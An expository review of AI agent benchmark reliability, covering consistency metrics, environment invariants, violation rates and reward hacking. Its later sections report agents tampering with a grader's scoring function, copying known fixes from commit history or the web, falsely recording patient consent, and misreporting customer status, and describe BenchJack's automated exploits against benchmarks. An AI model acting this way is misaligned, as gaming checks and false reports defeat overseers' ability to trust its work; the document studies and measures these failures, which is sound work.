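For a whole leaderboard, the tester can estimate what share of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated this share for nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, meaning a particular model with a particular scaffold. For the models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, because changing the scaffold often changed which model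 did better.

Adding similar tasks would help little. Even infinitely many would raise the figure for models by at most 0.097, because most of these benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected figure more, from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Neighbours on a leaderboard can be in the wrong order despite the high figures for complete systems. A field that includes both very weak and very strong agents is easy to rank overall, but in the pooled analysis, many neighbouring models had close to an even chance of being in the opposite order. The data rarely include repeated runs, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate run-to-run variation from other leftover noise. Some of the scaffold effect on airline tasks may come from the ungraded runs that the leaderboard's archive stores as failures.

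### Princeton's measure of consistency

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the paper by Rabanser and colleagues, uses a measure that doesn't depend on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Its *outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of

(2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the observed success rate on the task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose results were not unanimous. Princeton corrected it after four readers independently reported the error.

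Average outcome consistency equals 1 − 4W, with W calculated from the observed rates. By this measure, GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-5 at GAIA's Level 3 (about 0.83 against 0.62), although GPT-5 had the higher ICC. An agent that always fails also gets a high outcome consistency, so the measure should be reported with a success rate. On the tracker, the least accurate of 15 agents has an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80. The agent with the highest overall reliability has an accuracy of 74.6% and an outcome consistency of 0.83.

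This score also depends on the number of runs. A task on which the agent has an even chance of success should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all agree. Princeton deliberately describes the runs it observed and does not estimate the underlying success rate. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

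Princeton tests each agent on GAIA and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. Its measure of overall reliability combines consistency, robustness (whether the agent copes with faults, changed formats and reworded instructions) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). The main finding is that accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

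Princeton also describes outcome consistency as low, but the four highest-ranked agents now score between 0.81 and 0.87. A score of 0.85 could mean that 15% of tasks succeeded in exactly half their runs and the rest had the same result every time. Whether that is low depends on the use, and an airline would find it alarming in a system that issues refunds without supervision.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Another likely reason is that weaker models fail the hard tasks every time.

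Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that agents will become reliable anyway as they improve. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Under the formula, an agent with 95% accuracy cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.81, whereas one with 70% accuracy could have anything from 0.16 to 1. At 70%, an agent that always fails the same tasks is much easier to work with than one whose failures change between runs, because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

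### What if the user can try again?

Many users do not need an agent to succeed every time. A programmer can run a coding agent five times and keep the version that works, so pass@5 seems closer to the value she gets than pass^5. DeepSWE-Preview lost 11 points at temperature 0, which suggests that variation can even be useful.

The argument depends on the user being able to recognise a success, and pass@k assumes that her check is perfect. Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of attempts, and the user's check accepts every correct result and one wrong result in ten. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of producing a correct result that is accepted and a 7% chance of producing a wrong result that is accepted. If the user retries until the check accepts a result, that result is correct 81% of the time, however many attempts she allows. On a harder task, where the agent succeeds in only 5% of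 attempts and the user needs retries more, the accepted result is correct only 34% of the time.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that retries can work well with a good check. When they chose the best of three attempts using data available to the agent, the result on a hidden set of a million flights also improved. They first rejected any attempt that broke the task's data rules. Ten of the 312 runs had done so, including the seven with the highest scores, so a user who kept the best score could easily have chosen one of them. Although three attempts were enough to get a better program, they were far too few to rank the agents.

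Failed attempts must also be harmless. A programmer can delete a bad patch, but an airline can't easily reverse a refund or a cancellation. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents that act alone need to be much more reliable than agents whose work a person reviews.

| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Someone can check each attempt, and failures are cheap and reversible | pass@k, with the cost of *k* attempts |
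| The agent gets one attempt, and each failure costs about the same | pass@1 |
| The agent must handle the same request correctly *k* times | pass^k |
| The agent must complete *k* different tasks, chosen at random, without a failure | pass@1 to the power *k* |

The calculation in the last row gave the wrong pass^5 earlier, but it is correct for five different tasks if they are independent. The agent that averages 0.75 has a 24% chance of completing all five. This is lower than its 52% chance of completing a single task five times in a row, because a random set of five tasks will usually include some on which the agent is inconsistent.

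## What must stay true of the environment, and how are violations counted?

Measures such as pass^k compare repeated runs of a task, so every run must start in the same state, and only the agent and the simulated customer may change it. Software engineers call such conditions invariants. In a banking program, one invariant might be that a transfer between two accounts leaves their combined balance unchanged. Programmers often check an invariant with an *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error if the condition is false, so that they find the fault where it occurred.

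A benchmark needs two kinds of invariants. *Evaluation invariants* concern the test itself, and when one fails, the developers need to repair the benchmark. *Task invariants* limit what the agent may do to the environment, and a violation is usually evidence about the agent's behavior.

| Kind | What must hold | Typical check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The initial state earns no reward | grade it before the agent acts |
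| Evaluation | The reference state earns full reward | grade the reference solution |
| Evaluation | Every run starts from the specified state | compare hashes |
| Evaluation | Runs do not affect one another | give each run its own copy of the environment |
| Task | Unrelated records stay unchanged | compare the states before and after |
| Task | Totals still balance | recalculate them from the records |
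| Task | The agent does nothing prohibited | check each action when it happens |

### Checks before the agent acts

*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on an agent that operates a computer through its screen, sets a minimum requirement for its training tasks. If *E*₀ is the initial state, *E*\* the reference end state and *R* the grader, then

*R*(*E*₀) = 0 and *R*(*E*\*) = 1

These are the do-nothing and reference tests for graders. Here, a task must pass them to enter the collection, and developers rerun them after every repair.

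Refusal tasks cannot meet this requirement if the grader checks only the database, because their initial and reference states are identical. The developers can drop these tasks or have the grader also check something else, such as the conversation.

A task can also be accidentally complete before the agent acts. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) presents DigiWorld, a benchmark built at Meta from 15 simulated phone apps. It combines 387 task templates with different names and amounts, databases, colour themes and starting screens, which gives more than 3.2 million configurations. If the task is to send $50 to Alice, one of the databases might already contain such a payment. DigiWorld's *triviality filter* runs the complete grader on each initial state and excludes any configuration that passes.

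Other programs check that each configuration is possible, for instance that the account holds enough money for the transfer and that the address book has room for another entry. D'Oro and colleagues judge that none of ten earlier benchmarks automatically checks all its configurations in this way.

The filter finds only tasks that need no action at all. If the grader accepts a payment to anyone, the initial state still fails and the task gets through. *UI-Mate* acknowledges a related weakness in its own requirement, since the reference state and the grader can reflect the same misreading of the instruction. To make this less likely, one AI system builds the two states and another writes the grader from the task specification, without seeing how the first system reached the reference state.

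In a benchmark like DigiWorld, runs start from different states by design, so the invariant is that each run starts from the state its configuration specifies. A fair comparison gives every agent the same configurations.

Developers can verify the starting state with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents of a file or table. If a single character changes, the hash almost certainly changes too, so developers can compare two large environments quickly by comparing their hashes. They usually have to exclude details such as creation times first, because these differ between otherwise identical copies.

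Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, apply this idea to 40 tasks that use a computer's real calendar, notes, reminders and email. An AI checker builds each environment twice from a clean state and compares *snapshots*, or records of the state at one moment. These snapshots vary in detail:

| Part of the environment | What the snapshot records | What could differ unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
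| Files | hashes of all paths and contents | very little |
| Calendar | hash of the events in the next 30 days | later events |
| Reminders | names | due dates |
| Notes | titles | the text |
| Email | number of messages under each label | the messages themselves |

Matching snapshots therefore show only that two environments agree in the parts the snapshots cover. The checker also scores tasks out of 100 on four criteria, including reproducibility, and accepts those that score above 80, so a task could lose points for reproducibility and still be accepted. Human reviewers then examined 46 accepted tasks and rejected 6. It would be safer to make reproducibility a separate requirement, since a good score for difficulty can't make up for an environment that changes between runs.

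The agent's own memory can also carry information from one run to the next. Liang and colleagues therefore start every run with a fresh agent, and they run the tasks one at a time because two agents running at once could change the same calendar. In a small experiment, they moved some of the instructions for four tasks into the persistent memory of an agent built on Qwen3.5-Plus. Adding irrelevant entries to that memory lowered the average score from 67.3 to 44.0, and adding false but plausible ones lowered it to 33.8. Four tasks and one model are too few to estimate the usual size of the effect, but entries left over from earlier runs could plausibly have a similar effect.

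For scientific computing tasks, the output matters more than the state of the machine. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 600 of its 97,659 training environments and required the reference program to reproduce the reference output in two independent executions. If the infrastructure failed during this check, the environment was marked as unverified. Of the 600 environments, 573 met all the audit criteria.

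### Checks during and after the run

Once the agent has finished, a program can compare the final state with the saved initial state and list every difference. Suppose an airline customer asks to move a flight to Friday and add one bag for $50, and the comparison finds five changes:

| Change | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The flight moves from Thursday to Friday | required |
| The number of bags rises from 0 to 1 | required |
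| The payment history gains a charge of $50 | required |
| The customer's gift card loses $70 | violation: the totals do not balance |
| Another customer's booking loses its insurance | violation: the record is unrelated |

A grader that looks only for the three required changes would pass this run. Checks for unwanted changes are often called collateral-damage checks. In AppWorld, whose tasks involve simulated versions of apps such as Venmo and Gmail, the grader checks the final database against several assertions that people wrote for the task, as *ProST* (2025) explains. One assertion can require that the agent sent the right payment, and another that it sent no others. Because these assertions detect changes only in the records they cover, they can miss unexpected changes that would appear in a complete list of differences between the initial and final databases.

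*UI-Mate* also introduces OSWorkerBench, a set of 100 office tasks whose graders check for extra records as well as missing or incorrect ones. Its developers tested each grader on deliberately altered end states, including some in which the agent had done more than the task required. They set the expected score for each state before running the grader, so its result could not influence their expectations.

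Comparing the environment's state before and after a run cannot reveal an action that the agent later reversed. It also cannot always show the order of events, such as whether consent came before a change. The software can catch these violations by checking each rule at the moment the agent acts.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) is a benchmark built around such checks. It contains 47 simulated cases, called worlds, based on real patient advocacy cases. In one, the agent must obtain a new walker for a patient by finding out which insurer pays, getting a prescription and placing the order. Whenever the agent acts, fixed rules determine whether it has the necessary permission, whether its facts come from a source it has already confirmed, and whether the action is prohibited. A run earns a *strict pass* only if it achieves every required outcome and breaks none of these rules.

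The rules involve no judgment, but a language model first translates the agent's requests into operations the software recognises. A mistranslation could create a false violation or conceal a real one. Vasudevan and colleagues tested the translator on requests from routes known to work, but did not measure its accuracy on the runs they scored.

### What end-state scores hide

Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, agents achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs, and 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. The agent lacked a necessary permission in 164 of the 254 runs, acted or wrote something without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88. (Some runs belong to more than one group.)

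The models also ranked differently on strict passes than on outcomes. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, and Grok 4.6 did so in 66.0%, but both earned a strict pass in 52.5%. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on outcomes and tied for seventh on strict passes. The 95% intervals for the strict-pass rates are typically 22 percentage points wide, so these results do not establish which of the leading models is best.

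When the same model completed the same case both with and without a violation, the run with the violation took six more steps on average, so breaking the rules did not save effort. Ignorance of the rules did not fully explain the violations. Agents that had opened the guide on consent still broke a permission rule in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that had not, though the agents chose for themselves whether to open it.

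Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found a larger problem in τ-bench. Their method, called *procedure-aware evaluation*, examines how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. A run counts only if it earns the benchmark's reward and also meets six criteria:

- The agent's actions comply with the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are accurate.
- It does what it says it has done or will do.
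- It reports data correctly.
- It respects the customer's wishes.
- It answers the customer's questions.

They call a rewarded run that fails any of these a *corrupt success*.

| Model | Tasks | Original success rate | Success with no violation | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
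| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the shop tasks, Mistral had a higher original score than Kimi but a lower one once violations counted. Counting violations reduced consistency even more. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the shop tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

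One airline run shows what a database comparison can miss. A customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a "regular" member, and then transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the task required, so the run earned full reward. A colleague who trusted the note might have given her compensation she was not entitled to.

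The range of 27% to 78% includes successes in which the agent only made an incorrect statement, such as a wrong departure time, as well as those in which it did something forbidden. In the airline runs, GPT-5 had 13 successes with a policy-compliance violation, Kimi had 14 and Mistral had 23. With 50 tasks and four attempts at each, that is about 11%, 15% and 28% of their successes. Policy-compliance violations include mild cases, such as transferring a customer unnecessarily.

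GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. The researchers checked all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed violations in about 95% of them. Removing the false alarms would lower the airline figures by only two to four points. The researchers did not check the unflagged successes in the same way, so GPT-5 may have missed other violations, possibly including some in its own runs.

### Per run, per action and per opportunity

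A statement that an agent "breaks the rules 5% of the time" is incomplete without a denominator. Three are useful:

violation rate per run = runs with at least one violation / valid runs

violation rate per action = actions that break a rule / all actions

violation rate per opportunity = violations / occasions on which the rule applied

Take the rule that an agent must get the customer's consent before changing a booking, where each change is one opportunity to break it. Two invented agents each handle 100 conversations:

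| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,000 | 500 |
| Changes to bookings | 200 | 40 |
| Changes without consent | 20 | 10 |
| Conversations with such a change | 20 | 10 |
| **Rate per run** | **20%** | **10%** |
| **Rate per action** | **1%** | **2%** |
| **Rate per opportunity** | **10%** | **25%** |

B looks twice as safe as A per run, mainly because it changes few bookings. But it skips consent for a quarter of the bookings it does change, compared with a tenth for A. If B changed as many bookings as A and still skipped consent for a quarter of them, it would change 50 without consent.

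The rate per run suits an airline that wants to know how many conversations will contain a violation. The rate per opportunity is better for comparing how carefully two agents follow a rule. The rate per action is the easiest to distort, because harmless actions lower it. If A looked up every booking several extra times and took 4,000 actions in total, its rate would fall to 0.5% even though it behaved no better.

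Counting opportunities takes more work because someone has to define when each rule applies. For a consent rule, the software can count the protected operations. For a rule that unrelated records must stay unchanged, every database write is an opportunity.

A single run may also contain many violations. Vasudevan and colleagues recorded 1,365 permission violations, an average of 0.69 per run, but these occurred in only 256 of the 658 model-world pairs. Each pair was run three times, so at most 768 of the 1,974 runs (39%) contained a violation. Reporting 0.69 as the probability that a run contains a violation would greatly overstate it.

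The share of *successes* with a violation uses a different denominator, the number of successful runs, so it leaves out every run in which the agent broke a rule and also failed the task. A safety assessment should include those runs, because sharing a patient's records without consent does the same harm whether or not the agent completes the task.

If testers find no violations at all, the true rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound after *n* independent clean runs comes from the same formula as for re-graded work whose verdicts never changed, and it is close to 3/*n*:

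*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. Testers need about 3,000 clean runs to lower that bound to one in a thousand. Runs in which the rule never applied do not count towards *n*. If the agent changed a booking in only 40 of the 100 conversations, the bound on unauthorised changes is 7.5% of conversations with a change.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one task often aren't. When a model broke a permission rule in one of the patient-advocacy worlds, it did so in at least two of its three runs 68% of the time. For a model that broke no rules in 141 runs, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the violation rate per run. Treating each of the 47 worlds as one observation is more cautious, and gives an upper bound of about 6% on the share of similar worlds in which the model would break a rule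 at least once in three runs.

### Did the agent or the environment cause it?

If the environment causes a violation, for example when bookings from the previous run survive the reset or a server loses a record, the run is void because its reward does not measure the agent. If the agent causes the violation, the run is valid and belongs in the results. Discarding it would remove the behaviour that the invariant is meant to detect.

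Several projects separate environment and infrastructure faults from agent failures. If the translator in the patient-advocacy benchmark cannot interpret a request, Vasudevan and colleagues record an infrastructure failure and repeat the run with the same model, world and random seed. During training, *UI-Mate* keeps both successful and failed runs and discards only those corrupted by environment or infrastructure faults. D'Oro and colleagues left out eight shopping tasks from MobileWorld, another phone benchmark, because every run of every model had failed with the same message about missing data.

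Testers can often identify the cause of a violation from the records. The agent is not responsible if the hash was already wrong before its first action, or if a record changed when neither the agent nor the customer had done anything that could affect it. In other cases, testers can repeat the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. If the violation recurs, the actions probably caused it. If it doesn't, the original environment is suspect.

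Some failures remain hard to attribute to either the agent or the environment. In τ-bench, the simulated customer sometimes confirms a request and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent has no chance to act. Cao and colleagues found that their judge had blamed agents for broken promises in several such runs. Liang and colleagues report that runtime errors caused every failed call to the tools for messages and application state, and they acknowledge that scores may partly reflect permissions and software stability. *UI-Mate* labels the failed runs it analyses for training as caused by the model, external, mixed or unclear. The last two labels are useful because ambiguous runs don't all have to be forced into the first two.

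Benchmark maintainers should set the rule for voiding runs before anyone sees the rewards. Otherwise, a developer may look for environment faults only in failed runs. They should also publish the number of voided runs for each agent. If an agent often fills the disk and crashes the machine, repeating its runs until one is valid would give it extra attempts for crashes it caused.

### When a strict rule punishes good work

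An invariant can be too strict. In another τ-bench run that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer wanted to cancel a basic-economy ticket because of a family emergency. The policy prohibited cancelling the ticket or changing its date, so the agent refused and offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but her message also ended the conversation, so the agent never made the booking. The database stayed unchanged, and the run earned full reward.

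If the conversation had lasted one turn longer, the agent would have made a legitimate booking and received 0, because the grader required the whole database to match the reference. The booking would have satisfied the task's two narrower assertions, that the agent should not cancel the original reservation or change its flight. Narrow assertions allow solutions that the task's author did not foresee, but they leave more of the database unprotected. An intermediate option is to permit only listed changes, and to extend the list when reviewers find another valid solution.

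Developers can check before release whether a grader is too strict. *UI-Mate* tests its graders with equivalent solutions and near-misses. After every repair, the grader has to pass both tests again, so developers cannot fix strictness by making the grader accept everything.

Benchmark designers can also prove that a task can be completed within the rules. For each patient-advocacy world, a program searches for a safe route to all the required outcomes, and a second test then follows that route using only the tools and information an agent would have. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave such routes to two models, the models' strict-pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%, so the rules do not make most of these tasks impossible. However, finding one permitted route does not show that the rules allow every reasonable route.

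Developers can also test the invariants on saved runs by switching off one at a time, grading the runs again and having experts review those that change from fail to pass. Rules that almost every agent breaks deserve particular attention. In seven of the hardest worlds, agents achieved all the outcomes in 52 runs, but none of those runs was a strict pass, nearly always because of one missing permission per world.

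A high violation rate alone does not show that a rule is unfair. In one world, where the patient wants a mobility scooter, all 16 runs that achieved the outcomes included a false authorisation on a consent form. In the run the paper describes in detail, the agent ticked a box stating that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw his consent, although it had never asked him. Few people would consider a rule against such a false statement too strict.

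Other consent rules may be more debatable, and Vasudevan and colleagues describe them as design choices that do not replace the law or professional judgment. The study has no human baseline, but the source cases include the routes real advocates took. Grading those routes would be a good test of the rules, because a rule that experienced advocates regularly break while handling cases properly is probably too strict.

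## Can an agent earn the reward without doing the task?

A benchmark's invariants must also cover what the agent can access. Designers intend the agent to earn the reward by doing the task and having the grader check the result. If the agent can reach the answer, the grader or the score some other way, it can earn full reward without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It differs from a grader accepting an honest mistake because it happens when the benchmark fails to keep the agent separate from the answer, the grader or the score.

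*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves a programming-contest problem. o3 found that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

Other cases involve no tampering. A task in the benchmark AutoLab asks for an efficient sorting procedure, and the best one known is public. An agent got full reward by writing down the published procedure, with no sign that it had searched for one itself. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, count this as a failure too, although the agent broke no rule. Under their standard, *protocol validity*, a score supports a claim about an ability only if an agent needs that ability to succeed.

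### Near-perfect scores with no task solved

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026) tested how far reward hacking could go on ten popular benchmarks. They first reviewed known cases and sorted the weaknesses behind them into eight classes.

| Class of weakness | Property that should hold |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent cannot change the environment in which the grader runs |
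| Answers supplied with the test | The agent cannot reach the reference answers |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader never runs the agent's output as part of its own program |
| Instructions to a model judge | The judge can tell the agent's text from its own instructions |
| Weak text matching | Only a correct answer matches |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Every run that passes has gone through the full check |
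| Trust in unverified output | The score rests on evidence that the agent cannot alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has only the access that the task needs |

They then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The coding agent maps how the benchmark runs and where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. It searches the code for the eight classes of weakness and records which tasks each flaw affects. Finally, it writes an exploit and refines it to get the highest possible score without attempting the tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, with an ordinary agent, and can use only the information and actions available to a model during a run.

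BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld and WebArena. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of very different tasks, where the exploit worked on fewer than 90% of tasks. The audit found 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The benchmark-wide flaws were mostly responsible for the high scores. Isolation failures and trust in unverified output each contributed to the main exploit on four benchmarks. For example, SWE-bench Verified runs the tests in the same container as the agent's code and accepts the resulting test report without verifying it.

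These figures show that exploits are possible, but not that any published score depended on one. BenchJack's coding agent had the benchmark's source code and was told to look for weaknesses, whereas an agent in a normal run is trying to fix a bug and may never notice the grader. Even if every task in a benchmark is exploitable, the agents on its leaderboard may not have exploited any of them. Finding out whether a score is affected requires examining the runs behind it.

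Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits then almost always failed, but BenchJack found new ones in the repaired versions. Only four repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Repairs worked poorly where the agent and the grader shared an environment, as in SWE-bench Verified and the audited version of Terminal-Bench, because the patches didn't separate the two.

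On the four benchmarks with better separation, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack and the repair three times. The exploitable share fell below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, where BenchJack found no further exploits but a different attacker still might. A grader that rejected everything would also reach zero, so developers should repeat the known-answer tests after each repair.

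### Copied fixes in real runs

The best-documented shortcut in real runs is copying an existing solution. SWE-bench and its successors use bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the fix is often on the public web. In some versions of these benchmarks, the agent's container also included the project's commit history, which contained the fix.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models, discovered this. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training rose by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. The agent had been finding the fixes in the project's history. After the team removed the later history, agents looked for the project on GitHub. After the team blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and package registries, though not always successfully.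 Poolside could not switch off the network because some benchmarks have tasks that require downloads.

Models differ in how often they do this. According to VentureBeat, the data company Datacurve judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had passed by copying from the history in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed, while most models ignored the history. Datacurve produces a rival benchmark, DeepSWE.

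The most detailed figures come from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent had found the fix on the web, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the project's history.

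Cursor then ran the benchmarks again in a sealed environment, with the old history removed and the network limited to package registries.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
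| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Sealing the environment changed the ranking as well as the scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points before sealing and trailed it by 4.5 points afterwards. These numbers are more credible because Cursor published them despite having a commercial reason to make Composer look good.

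An agent that retrieves a fix may still be able to solve the task without it. If every retrieved fix in the audit counted as a failure, the score of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro would fall from 87.1% to about 32%. It still scored 73.0% in the sealed environment, so it had evidently retrieved fixes for many tasks it could solve itself. Opus 4.6 may have done the same, which would explain why it lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor sealed the environment, although Datacurve had found it copying.

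The sealed score is also an imperfect measure of skill, because the model may remember some fixes from training and the restrictions block documentation that a programmer would normally consult. The size of the gap also depends on the containers and the prompt. Cursor's containers dated from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed future commit history, and agents tried more shortcuts when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

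Removing the answer does not stop agents from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. These attempts could not earn any reward, so they are evidence of the models' habits, not of inflated scores. Gui argues that models learn the habit from training environments that leak answers. Poolside's weekend jump illustrates how that could happen, because the training run rewarded the agent for whatever made the tests pass.

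The environment can also accidentally lead an agent to look for an existing solution. In one of Cursor's runs, the agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 using the copy of the program installed in its container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that a solution already existed and started looking for it.

### Did the shortcut produce the score?

An agent that opens a file containing the answer may never use it, and an answer it copies may earn nothing. Shao and colleagues therefore require evidence of three links before they call a score misleading:

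1. The benchmark exposed a shortcut.
2. The agent used it.
3. The grader gave credit for the result.

They make an exception for the second link when the fault is in the grader itself, for example when it gives full marks to an empty submission.

The HackDetect system uses a language model to check each suspicious event against the benchmark's rules, the trajectory, the submitted work and the grader's record. It was applied to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share of misleading runs was highest on Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems from OpenAI, at 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%). In most of those 331 runs, the agent had found the paper the problem was based on and copied its solution. On AutoLab the share was 24 of 36. It was at most 21.7% in every other group of runs, and zero in five of them.

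Shao and colleagues selected the SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro runs because they already looked suspicious, so the figures for those benchmarks (23 of 106 and 14 of 130, respectively) do not estimate how common copying is on them. They selected runs the same way for three other benchmarks.

In the published Frontier Science results, 494 of 960 runs passed, a recorded success rate of 51.5%. Counting the 331 misleading passes as failures lowers the rate to 17.0%, or 163 runs.

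To measure the effect of a shortcut, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without it from the score with it:

mislead gap = score with the shortcut − score without the shortcut

The gap ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the five cases with a suitable comparison. In one, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which, but the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. These cases show how large the distortion can be, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to show its usual size.

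A controlled experiment can test more directly whether success comes from having the answer. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* gave three models 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, and presented each question through four kinds of tool. The models answered every question under three conditions: with the normal sources, with the correct answer added to one source, and with a wrong answer added in the same way.

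| Model | Normal sources | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Success was 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. About 8 of Llama's 26 points arose because the wrong answer lowered its success. The leak also distorted the comparison between models, since the larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points with normal sources but the two were practically level when the answer was available. Because the experimenters planted the answers, these results don't show how often agents come across answers in ordinary benchmarks.

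### Reading the runs afterwards

Most of the evidence on real runs comes from people or models reading trajectories. This can reveal shortcuts that nobody foresaw, but it also produces false alarms. Hall and Thompson measured both, using transcripts labelled for misbehaviour by people at the evaluation group METR. When they set the threshold so that each model wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives the figure as about 98%.

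That sounds excellent, but its value depends on how common reward hacking is. Suppose an auditor with these error rates reads 10,000 runs:

| | 2% of runs are hacks | 50% of runs are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks caught | 196 of 200 | 4,900 of 5,000 |
| Clean runs flagged | 490 | 250 |
| Flagged runs that are hacks | 29% | 95% |

In the first case, a reviewer has to read about 700 transcripts to confirm fewer than 200 hacks. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet practical for catching almost every case.

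The correction for a grader's known error rates also works for an auditor, so the estimated rate of hacks can be good even when most flags are wrong. Here it recovers the true rate of 2% from the 6.9% of runs flagged. But when hacks are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed rate of false alarms. If the auditor really flagged 4% of clean runs and the tester assumed 5%, the estimate would be 0.9%, less than half the true rate.

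A detector that is accurate on one set of transcripts may be less accurate on another. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, HackDetect found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones. Because it missed more copied solutions than it wrongly flagged genuine ones, the 67.0% for that benchmark may be too low. The Wikipedia experiment included a simple detector that looked for a single source matching both the question and the agent's answer. It separated leaked from earned successes with an AUROC of at least 0.92 for each model. When the experimenters split the answer between two sources, the AUROC fell to 0.38 for one model and 0.14 for another, worse than guessing, although both models still benefited from the leak.

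Some cases are hard even for people to classify. In a Terminal-Bench task to recreate a program for rendering images, Poolside's agent found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because relating a problem to a solved one is an important part of programming. They also note that a judge calibrated on known shortcuts will detect only those, so they still review samples of runs by hand.

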